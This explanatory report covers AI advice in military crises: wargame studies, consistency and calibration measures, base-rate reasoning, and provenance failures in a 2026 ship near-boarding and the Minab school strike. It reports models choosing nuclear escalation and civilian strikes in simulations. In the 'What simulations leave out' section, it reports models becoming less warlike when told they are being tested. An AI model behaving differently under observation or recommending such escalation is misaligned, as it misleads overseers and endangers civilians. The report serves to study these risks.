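Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. On an escalation scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war, its median peak was 175 without a deadline, about the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, above a strategic nuclear threat. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th.

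The difference is large, but the evidence is thin. Zero wins in four games is compatible with a true win rate of up to 60%, and six wins in eight with one as low as 35%. Payne ran only 21 games and warns that this is too few for statistical confidence in every finding. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Because the games used different scenarios, they do not show how often GPT-5.2 would make the same choice in the same situation. A team still has good reason to add "we must decide by midnight" to its test questions and see whether the advice changes.

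Elbaum and Panter tested whether users could reduce escalation themselves. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, in a version of Rivera's wargame and ran each setting ten times. The wargame scores each action, from -2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
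| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to plan for unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Lowering the temperature also narrowed the range of scores, from about 1–12 to 1–5, probably because this model's most likely actions were fairly mild. With a model whose most likely actions were attacks, a lower temperature could have the opposite effect.

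Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a simple instruction can help, but if fewer than 50 extra words can cut escalation by more than half, two officers with different standard instructions may get very different advice from the same model. The model took no nuclear action in the ten simulations with the de-escalation instruction, but ten simulations are too few to rule out a rate of one in four. The researchers also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so lower escalation does not necessarily mean better advice.

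Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, counted how many simulations included at least one strike on a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. This measure suits crisis work because an average could hide a single disastrous choice. In 30 simulations per model, Gemini 2.5 chose such a strike in 16.7%, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. With so few runs, the true rate could lie between about 6% and 35% for Gemini and between 47% and 83% for Llama, so the gap between those two is unlikely to be due to chance.

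Drinkall also moved the same crisis between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The location had no significant effect on strikes against civilian targets, but it did affect strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations. Gemini chose these strikes 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. A team counting only civilian targets would have missed this. Half of the 30 available actions involved force, and Drinkall acknowledges that the list may have encouraged aggression.

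### Repeated runs in 2026

The largest of these tests is the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which includes 76 scenarios about escalation. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to choose how a nuclear-armed state should respond. The five options ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times at temperature 1.

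A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. The researchers shuffled the options before each run, so these figures combine the effects of random draws and option order.

All five answers matched on 43% of questions, but the model may have been more consistent than that figure suggests. If it had given its most common answer 85% of the time on every question, all five would have matched on only 44% of questions. At least four would have matched on 84%, however, and the actual figure was 67%, so the disagreement was concentrated in certain questions. A team that runs a similar test should find out which questions split its model most.

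The counts also show why a team should look at variation and severity together. DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats or strikes more often than most models, but 78% of those recommendations came from questions where it also gave non-nuclear answers. A reviewer who saw one of its nuclear recommendations could often have got a milder one by asking again. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

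The choice of country affected the models' advice more than the framing did. Across all models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when North Korea was the country making the decision and 10% when it was the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike changed a model's rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies and some of the variation may be appropriate.

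*ALLMTS* (2026) uses a similar method in medicine. It compares four ways of using a language model to judge how urgently patients need care, with ten runs of each on each of 50 cases. It reports a flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's judgement changed between runs. The method that searched the web was the least consistent, with a flip rate of 26% (13 of the 50 cases), possibly because its searches returned different pages. A method that gave the model a medical guideline to read was much more consistent, but it got one case wrong in all ten runs.

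Researchers have also begun to put the same question repeatedly to models released in the past few months. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a test of 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with 30 requests for each version of the prompt. The test is about risk prediction, not crisis advice, but a crisis team could use the same design.

### What simulations leave out

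A model may behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, casualties and cost, and repeated each combination ten times. He then added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

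A model that seldom recommends force when a question looks like a test may therefore recommend it more often in real work. Chupilkin signalled the test with an unusually direct sentence, so his experiment does not show how models react to subtler signs. He reports averages but not the spread between repetitions, so the experiment also does not show whether the sentence made the answers more consistent.

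Most simulations also differ from real advice in form. The model often plays a national leader and picks from a list, while a real adviser can ask for more information or propose something new. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of their answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, an option the original list did not include.

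Simulations usually test a general model without the documents, instructions and search tools that an organisation adds, so their results may not apply to the finished product. The results also don't show what a commander would do with the advice.

Studies often also lack a human comparison. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to experts, who they note can disagree sharply. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether five runs of a model disagree more than five experienced planners would. Advice that varies little can also be wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models gave highly stable answers to a genetics task, but those answers agreed poorly with the reference answers.

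An organisation can get closer to real conditions by testing the finished system. It can enter questions from past exercises through the same screen its officers use, with the usual documents attached and no mention of a test. It should repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model or its own staff change the standard instructions.

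## Estimating how often the output is wrong

To find out how often an AI system is wrong, a team has to compare a sample of the system's output with answers obtained some other way. Asking the system again is not enough, as the closed bridge example showed. Besides the error rate, a reviewer needs to know how likely a particular alert is to be right. If smugglers are rare, most of the ships that an accurate system flags will be innocent.

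### Five kinds of error

Suppose the naval staff uses an AI system to screen passing ships for banned cargo, write a report on each ship it flags, and suggest what to do. Its output can be wrong for several reasons, and a check that finds one kind of error may miss another.

| Error | Example | Check that can find it | Do repeated runs expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | The report cites a port inspection that never took place | Look for the inspection in the port's own records | Often, because invented details tend to change |
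| Misread input | The report gives 400 tonnes of cargo, and the manifest gives 40 | Compare the report with the manifest | Sometimes, but a blurred scan can cause the same misreading every time |
| Stale data | The report names an owner who sold the ship in May | Check the date of the record and ask a current source | No |
| Missed case | The system does not flag a ship that carries missile parts | Inspect some unflagged ships | Only if some runs flag the ship |
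| Missing option | The advice is to board the ship or let it go, and omits following it to port | List the options before reading the advice | Only if another run includes the option |

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for a false answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

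The wording of a question affects how often a model fabricates. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked several models about non-existent concepts. They made up a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but wrongly accepted that it existed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did. A reviewer who finds an unfamiliar company in a report should therefore ask the model whether it exists before asking what it does, and look it up whatever the answer. The overall fabrication rate ranged from 7.3% for one model to 73.3% for another. Models that declined to explain non-existent concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

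Misreading a radar signal can be deadly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Troops followed its recommendation to fire and killed both crew members, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

A missing option is harder to notice than a false statement, because everything in the advice may be true. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues asked people to rate 240 model answers, including advice on whether to engage or withdraw from another ship. On a five-point scale, average ratings for plausibility and ease of acting on the answer were between 3.4 and 4.2, while the average for showing assumptions and sources was 2.43. The study shows that advice can seem ready to use without making its assumptions and sources clear, though the raters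 often disagreed with one another. It does not measure how often such advice is wrong, because the raters judged how the answers came across, not whether they were correct.

To estimate an error rate, the staff should pick reports at random and have someone work out the right answers without seeing the AI's. If 4 of 100 reports are wrong, the true rate is probably between 1% and 10%. They should count each kind of error separately, and refusals separately from errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, penalises a wrong guess more than an admission of ignorance. A system that answers 80 questions correctly and declines 20 is safer than one that answers 80 correctly and gets 20 wrong.

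### Calibration

Some systems give a confidence percentage with each answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

To measure calibration, the staff can group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. Its average confidence is 78% and it is right 71% of the time, so it is overconfident by 7 points. But this average hides the fact that the first group is overconfident by 15 points and the second underconfident by 5. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by averaging the size of the gaps:

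$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert a_m - c_m\rvert = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $a_m$ is the share of answers in group $m$ that are right, and $c_m$ is the average confidence in that group.

Good calibration does not guarantee useful confidence figures. If the model gave 71% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the reviewer could not tell which answers to doubt. The Brier score captures both problems:

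$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

Models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that their average confidence was 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given range. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance, calculated from American life tables, was 9.6%. The models were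 often underconfident on easy questions, but crisis decisions are more likely to resemble the hard ones.

Newer models vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, which scores 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, had the worst score, at 0.367, so a team cannot assume that an update improves calibration.

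Calibration can also fail on a particular task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could judge an author's age and found that stated confidence did not predict correctness for five of six leading models. The models differed consistently in their average confidence, so stated confidence was a better indicator of which model had produced an answer than of whether the answer was right. This was one narrow task, but the result gives a team good reason to measure calibration on its own questions. If answers with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, the reviewer can use 75% instead.

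### Semantic entropy and agreement between runs

A team can also estimate a model's confidence from how much its answers vary. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues tested in *Nature*, describes how widely the answers are spread across different meanings. The team asks the same question several times and groups answers that imply each other, so "It loaded in Rotterdam" and "Rotterdam was the loading port" go together. It then calculates

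$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all ten answers name Rotterdam, the entropy is 0. If six name Rotterdam, three Antwerp and one Hamburg, it is about 0.90. This version uses only the counts, and another uses the model's own probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Across these, it had a 79% chance of ranking a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, compared with 69% for a measure that ignored meaning and 50% for a coin toss. The researchers stated that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

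*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether repeated runs can reveal errors that recur every time. The study sampled 15 more answers for each wrong one and separated errors that recurred in every run from those that changed. It then tested how well semantic entropy, a measure of how much answers vary in meaning, detects each kind. On a 0-to-1 scale where a coin toss scores 0.5, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for changing errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 for constant ones. Part of this result follows from the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of zero. More worryingly, larger models made fewer changing errors but about as many constant ones, or slightly more, so repeated runs may expose a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve. The tests used open models from 2024, and the proportions may differ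 for current ones.

Common misconceptions are a likely source of constant errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on a set of questions that people often get wrong. A fabrication can also look more certain when it follows another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for a fabrication that directly followed another than for the one that began the series. For example, once a report contains an invented port inspection, the model may build on it by inventing the inspector's findings. Chakrabarti tested only models with up to eight billion parameters.

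A model's runs may agree on an answer because it is true, because a mistaken claim was common in the training data, or because of the order of the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family to difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model in the same family gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate.

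GPT-4.1 is an old model, but Ding found a similar problem in a small test (48 questions) of Claude Opus 4.7. When at least 80% of the model's runs on a question gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 36% of the time. A few questions in the set may have faulty reference answers. The questions were also chosen for their difficulty, so error rates would probably be lower on routine work.

Varying the question can expose some of this false agreement. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking the question in slightly different ways and combining the answers. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the smaller model's majority answer stayed the same in content on only 35% of questions.

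### Ten thousand ships

Suppose 10,000 ships pass through a strait and 5 of them carry banned cargo. The system flags 95% of the guilty ships and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 4.75 guilty ships on average, along with 99.95 of the 9,995 innocent ships. Of about 105 alerts, fewer than 5 are right:

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f} = \frac{4.75}{4.75 + 99.95} = 4.5\%$$

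Here $b$ is the base rate, or the share of all ships that are guilty, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate. The alert raises the probability that a ship is guilty from 0.05% to 4.5%, so a flagged ship is still probably innocent. A reviewer who hears that the system "catches 95% of smugglers" may mistakenly think the probability is 95%.

The Patriot crews in Iraq faced a similar imbalance. Brookings reports nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days. If a system had caught all nine missiles and wrongly flagged one flight in 1,000, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and only 18% of its alerts would have been right.

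A second check can help a great deal if it is independent, meaning that a ship misjudged by the first check is no more likely to be misjudged by the second than any other ship of its kind, innocent or guilty. If the second check is as accurate as the first, it flags 4.51 of the 4.75 guilty ships and 1.00 of the 99.95 innocent ones that the first flagged. A ship flagged by both checks is then 82% likely to be guilty. However, more smugglers get through, because the two checks together catch about 90% of guilty ships instead of 95%.

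If both checks use the same faulty database, the second check flags the same ships and the probability stays at 4.5%. The table shows that even a small overlap matters.

| Share of the first check's false alarms that the second repeats | Ships flagged by both | Probability that such a ship is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 5.5 | 82% |
| 10% | 14.5 | 31% |
| 50% | 54.5 | 8% |
| 100% (same database and same result) | 104.7 | 4.5% |

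A second language model's answer is often less independent of the first's than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so using two of the best systems does not guarantee independent opinions.

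Tan and colleagues found less overlap. Among questions on which one model repeated the same error in every run, a larger model from another company consistently made that error on only 9.6%. The two results are compatible because the larger model could answer many of those questions correctly, whereas the 87% figure covers only cases where the models had already answered wrongly and there were few wrong options. A second model can therefore correct the first when it is more accurate, but on questions that are difficult for both, matching answers are weak evidence that the answer is right.

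The staff can measure how often two models make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which researchers run each model five times on questions with known answers. They pair each run of one model with each run of the other, which gives 25 pairs per question, and count how often both give the same wrong answer. For a flagged ship, though, a photograph from a patrol aircraft or a call to the loading port is likely to be a more independent check than another model using the same records. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such check because the friend-or-foe identification had failed and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

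### When to act

Suppose $p$ is the probability that a ship is guilty, $F$ is the cost of boarding an innocent ship and $M$ is the cost of letting a guilty one go. Boarding has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, because it is a mistake only if the ship is innocent. Letting the ship go has an expected cost of $pM$. Boarding is the better choice when

$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

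If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for boarding is 1/(1+9), or 10%. A single alert means a probability of 4.5%, which does not justify boarding. If a ship fails two independent checks, the probability is 82%, far above the threshold.

The single alert justifies a second check if the result arrives in time and the check costs less than about 38% of a wrongful boarding. With these costs, letting a flagged ship go has an expected cost of 0.41 times the cost of a wrongful boarding. If the staff runs the check and boards only when it also flags the ship, the expected cost falls to 0.03 times, excluding the check itself.

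Under this rule, poor calibration can lead to the wrong action. In the life-expectancy test, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, well above a 10% threshold, but the true probability was 9.6%, which is below it.

A commander may object that nobody can say in a crisis how bad each error would be. Boarding an innocent ship, as American forces nearly did in 2026, could start a diplomatic conflict, and letting a guilty one go could give a militia missiles. It may seem absurd to call one error exactly nine times as bad as the other.

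The commander doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Boarding after one alert makes sense only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm. Boarding after two independent alerts makes sense unless a false alarm is more than 4.5 times as bad as a miss. Two officers who judge a miss to be 3 times and 15 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore both board after two alerts but not after one. Anyone who boards when the alert has a 4.5% chance of being right is already acting as if a miss were at least 21 times as bad, even if they refuse to state a ratio. The staff can discuss the range beforehand, when there is time.

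The objection is stronger when the harm depends on how another country will react. If a wrongful boarding might lead to anything from a formal complaint to a war, the plausible thresholds may be so far apart that the commander can't use the rule to decide whether to board. The rule also can't determine whether an action is lawful. If the law requires stronger evidence, the commander has to wait for it, even if boarding has the lower expected harm.

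### Why published accuracy figures transfer badly

Accuracy tests often include a far higher share of positive cases than real life does. If a manufacturer tested the ship-screening system on 100 guilty and 100 innocent ships, 95 of its 96 alerts (99%) would be right. In the strait, only 4.5% of its alerts would be right. The same problem affects measures of uncertainty. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) set its thresholds using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and warns that users must adjust them for other settings.

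Rare events also make the detection rate uncertain. If the system caught 19 of 20 known smugglers, the manufacturer could report 95%, but the true rate might be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The base rate can change too. The Patriot batteries went to Iraq prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the sky soon contained mostly friendly aircraft.

An adversary can deliberately make a system less accurate than it was in testing. Smugglers who learn that the system flags ships with gaps in their tracking data will keep their transmitters on and falsify the signal. If this cuts the detection rate to 50%, half of the guilty ships go unflagged and only 2.4% of alerts are right. Deception can also defeat two checks at once, because forged cargo papers can fool every system that reads them. Even without an adversary, battlefield conditions vary more than the limited data used to build and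 test a system, as Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, points out.

Finally, the staff may never find out whether the system was right. They can identify a false alarm by boarding the ship, but they rarely learn about a smuggler who gets through. In the example, only about one in 40,000 unflagged ships is smuggling, so random inspections would almost never find one. After an air strike, even a false alarm can be hard to confirm, because the strike may have destroyed the evidence. The staff can look for misses by running the records of known smugglers through the system, but smugglers who have never been caught may be harder to detect.

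## Passing an AI finding on without losing its source and doubts

An error rate helps a reviewer only if they know that an AI system produced the statement they are reviewing. In a crisis, several people may handle a finding before it reaches the person who decides. They shorten it, copy it into a form or merge it with other findings, and its source and the doubts about it can disappear. Provenance is the record of where a statement came from, when, and what people or software did to it afterwards. Lost sources and doubts contributed to two American failures in 2026, the near-boarding of the Chinese ship and the strike on the Iranian school.

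### The report on the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated among American forces. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the episode public on 18 September, when *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described how close the forces had come to acting on the report.

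An analyst gave an AI chatbot information from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted transmissions, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which the officers who received it treated as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's story. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

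This account rests on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that only two of them described the preparations to board. Neither the command nor the Pentagon answered CNN's questions, and the September coverage mentions no official inquiry. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Two weeks later, Keating wrote that it was still unknown exactly how the analyst had used AI and how the error was found.

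Other outlets dropped some of these doubts when they retold the story. CNN's sources described components for a weapons programme, but the headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* referred to "nuclear arms" on board. The article notes that nobody knows whether the analyst was aware of the mistake, while The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states as fact that the analyst did not detect it. Both outlets took the story from CNN, so a reader who finds it on several websites still has only CNN's four unnamed sources.

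### Where the warning signs disappeared

CNN's account gives the order of events but not the text of the intelligence report, so the middle column of this table is partly inferred from the fact that officials discovered the use of AI only on closer inspection.

| Step | What the next reader probably could not see | Record that would have kept it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst questions the chatbot | Whether the question already hinted at a suspicious cargo | The saved question |
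| The chatbot combines public and secret sources | Which source, if any, supported the nuclear claim | A link from the claim to a passage in a document |
| AI writes the standard report | That a chatbot had drawn the conclusion | A mark on every AI inference |
| The report circulates | Whether a second person had read the manifest | The checker's name and the date |
| Forces prepare to board | That the case for boarding depended on an unconfirmed claim | The doubt, in the same sentence as the claim |

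The third step probably did the most harm. An officer who receives a report in the standard format has good reason to think that an analyst has weighed the sources, because until recently somebody had to do that to write the report. A language model can produce the same format without anyone weighing the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad analysts have always failed to tell colleagues where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the data's origin.

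The analyst may also have been following local practice. Schuler reports that military organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying their output. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) attributes a count of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials. That count includes adults, and a UN document that cited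 it in July did not present it as final.

The Pentagon's own findings are still secret. Officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The fullest account so far is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry.

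The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Military Times cites. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly created coordinates from the old classification without checking it against current images, according to Just Security.

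Nobody needed AI to make this mistake, and nothing in the record had to be invented. The classification had been true once.

It is not established that Maven nominated the school. Officials told Bloomberg that staff fed the site into Maven as one of many potential targets, still with its old classification, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven may therefore have ranked a site that people had already listed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former military officials who say the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had built over decades. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

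Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true if someone has told the system to look. Before the strike, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information, though Bloomberg's sources could not explain why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, so these personnel were relying on a check that the company did not consider its job.

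A team that specialises in preventing civilian harm might have asked about the building. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for this work, which left Central Command's team with one person instead of ten. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Bloomberg's account does not establish whether a review would have caught the mistake.

### What has changed in Maven

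Bloomberg reported the repairs on 22 September. According to the summary in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command draws on more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

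These changes address the right fault. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new review had already caught some anomalies. But nobody has published how many stale records it misses, so a missing flag does not prove that someone has verified a site. Before the strike, personnel trusted Maven to raise an alarm, which it was apparently not designed to do. Now that it can, they have more reason to rely on it and may check even less themselves.

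Maven also cannot correct the military's master database. If it flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, a person still has to change the entry, or the old classification can return on the next list someone draws up. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He added that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies how the military already works.

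### Observations, inferences and dates

The first job in any report is to separate what someone observed from what a person or software concluded. For example, "the manifest lists industrial pumps" is an observation, while "the pumps are for a nuclear programme" is an inference. A simple test is to ask the writer to point to the place in the source that contains the statement. If they can't, the statement belongs under inferences, along with the name of the analyst or system that made it. An observation can still mislead, because a smuggler can forge a manifest, but the reader then knows which document to doubt.

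Every claim also needs a link to the exact page or image in the original source. If a second report repeats the chatbot's conclusion and a third cites the second, a commander may mistake a single error for three independent findings.

Minab shows why a record needs more than one date. When a clerk copies an old classification into a new target list, the entry may carry that day's date even if nobody has looked at the building for ten years. The record should give the date of the observation, the date when somebody last compared it with current evidence, and the date of the entry. For the school, it might have read "Revolutionary Guard facility; image from before 2013; no later check recorded; added to list February 2026". That line would give a reviewer a reason to ask for a new photograph. Without it, as the experts Albergotti interviewed point out, reviewers had little reason to doubt the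 target unless they compared new images with old ones.

### Marking and saving what the AI did

A label such as "AI-assisted" on the cover of a report gives the reader almost no information. The analyst in the ship case used AI both to draw a conclusion and to reformat a finding, and these tasks carry very different risks. Reformatting a sound finding can introduce a mistake, but a reader can compare the new text with the old. To check a conclusion drawn by a chatbot, the reader has to go back to the evidence. The label should therefore appear beside the passage and describe what the AI did there, for instance "AI inference, unconfirmed" or "AI wording, checked against the analyst's notes".

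Software should save the rest automatically: the full question, every document the system retrieved, the model version and settings, the unedited answer, and any changes people made later. Asking the question again after an incident is a poor substitute, because the answer may differ or the provider may have replaced the model. In the ship case, an investigator could have used these records to see whether the chatbot misread the manifest, misread an intercepted message or made up the connection between them, and each of these faults needs a different remedy.

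Missing records also slow an inquiry. Soon after the Minab strike, investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the outdated information had reached Central Command, according to a New York Times report relayed in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*.

Saved records also help staff find mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose an organisation finds that one version of its chatbot misreads cargo codes. If each report names the version that helped to write it, staff can find all the affected reports in an afternoon and warn the people who received them. Otherwise they have to reread every report or risk missing errors about other ships.

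### A second reader and an honest summary

Before anyone acts on a claim, a second person should open the original source. If the source is a manifest, for example, they should ask "what does the manifest list?" rather than "does this report look right?", which invites them to judge the writing. They must not ask the same chatbot for a summary, because the summary could be wrong for the same reason as the claim. They also have to check that the source supports the claim, since a chatbot can cite a real manifest that doesn't mention it.

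The person receiving a finding may lack permission to see a secret source behind it. In that case, someone who has permission can read the original and record their name, the date and whether the source supports the claim. A commander who is not allowed to read an intercepted message can then at least learn that someone else has read it.

Doubts are easiest to lose in the final summary. Suppose four people in turn shorten a report, and each has an 80% chance of keeping a caveat from the last paragraph. The caveat then reaches the commander about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Writers can improve that chance by putting the doubt in the same sentence as the claim. In "The ship may carry nuclear components, according to an unconfirmed AI inference", the doubt is harder to cut carelessly than a caveat two pages after a firm statement.

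### What American intelligence standards already require

Most of this procedure is older than chatbots. The US intelligence community, the group of agencies that includes the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, has two directives on the subject, both issued in January 2015. Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, explain their uncertainty, and describe how good their sources are. It lists the age of the information and whether it is still current among the factors that can affect a source's quality. Directive 206, on sourcing, calls for citations that let a reader trace the information, short descriptions of each source's strengths and weaknesses, and a summary of the evidence as a whole. The source descriptions let analysts convey how reliable a secret source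 is without identifying it.

An analyst who followed both directives would have had to state the basis for the nuclear claim and might have found that it had none. It is unclear whether the directives applied to the ship report, because they cover finished analysis that agencies distribute, and CNN's account does not specify what kind of report it was.

Their 2015 texts also leave gaps for AI because they assume that a human analyst makes the judgements. A chatbot's inference fits neither of their main categories, because nobody collected it as information and no analyst has reasoned it through. Listing the chatbot as a source would make anything it invented look like evidence. If the analyst listed only the manifest and the intercepted messages, the citations would be genuine but the conclusion would still be unsupported. An AI inference therefore needs its own category until an analyst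 has worked through the evidence and is willing to put their name to the conclusion.

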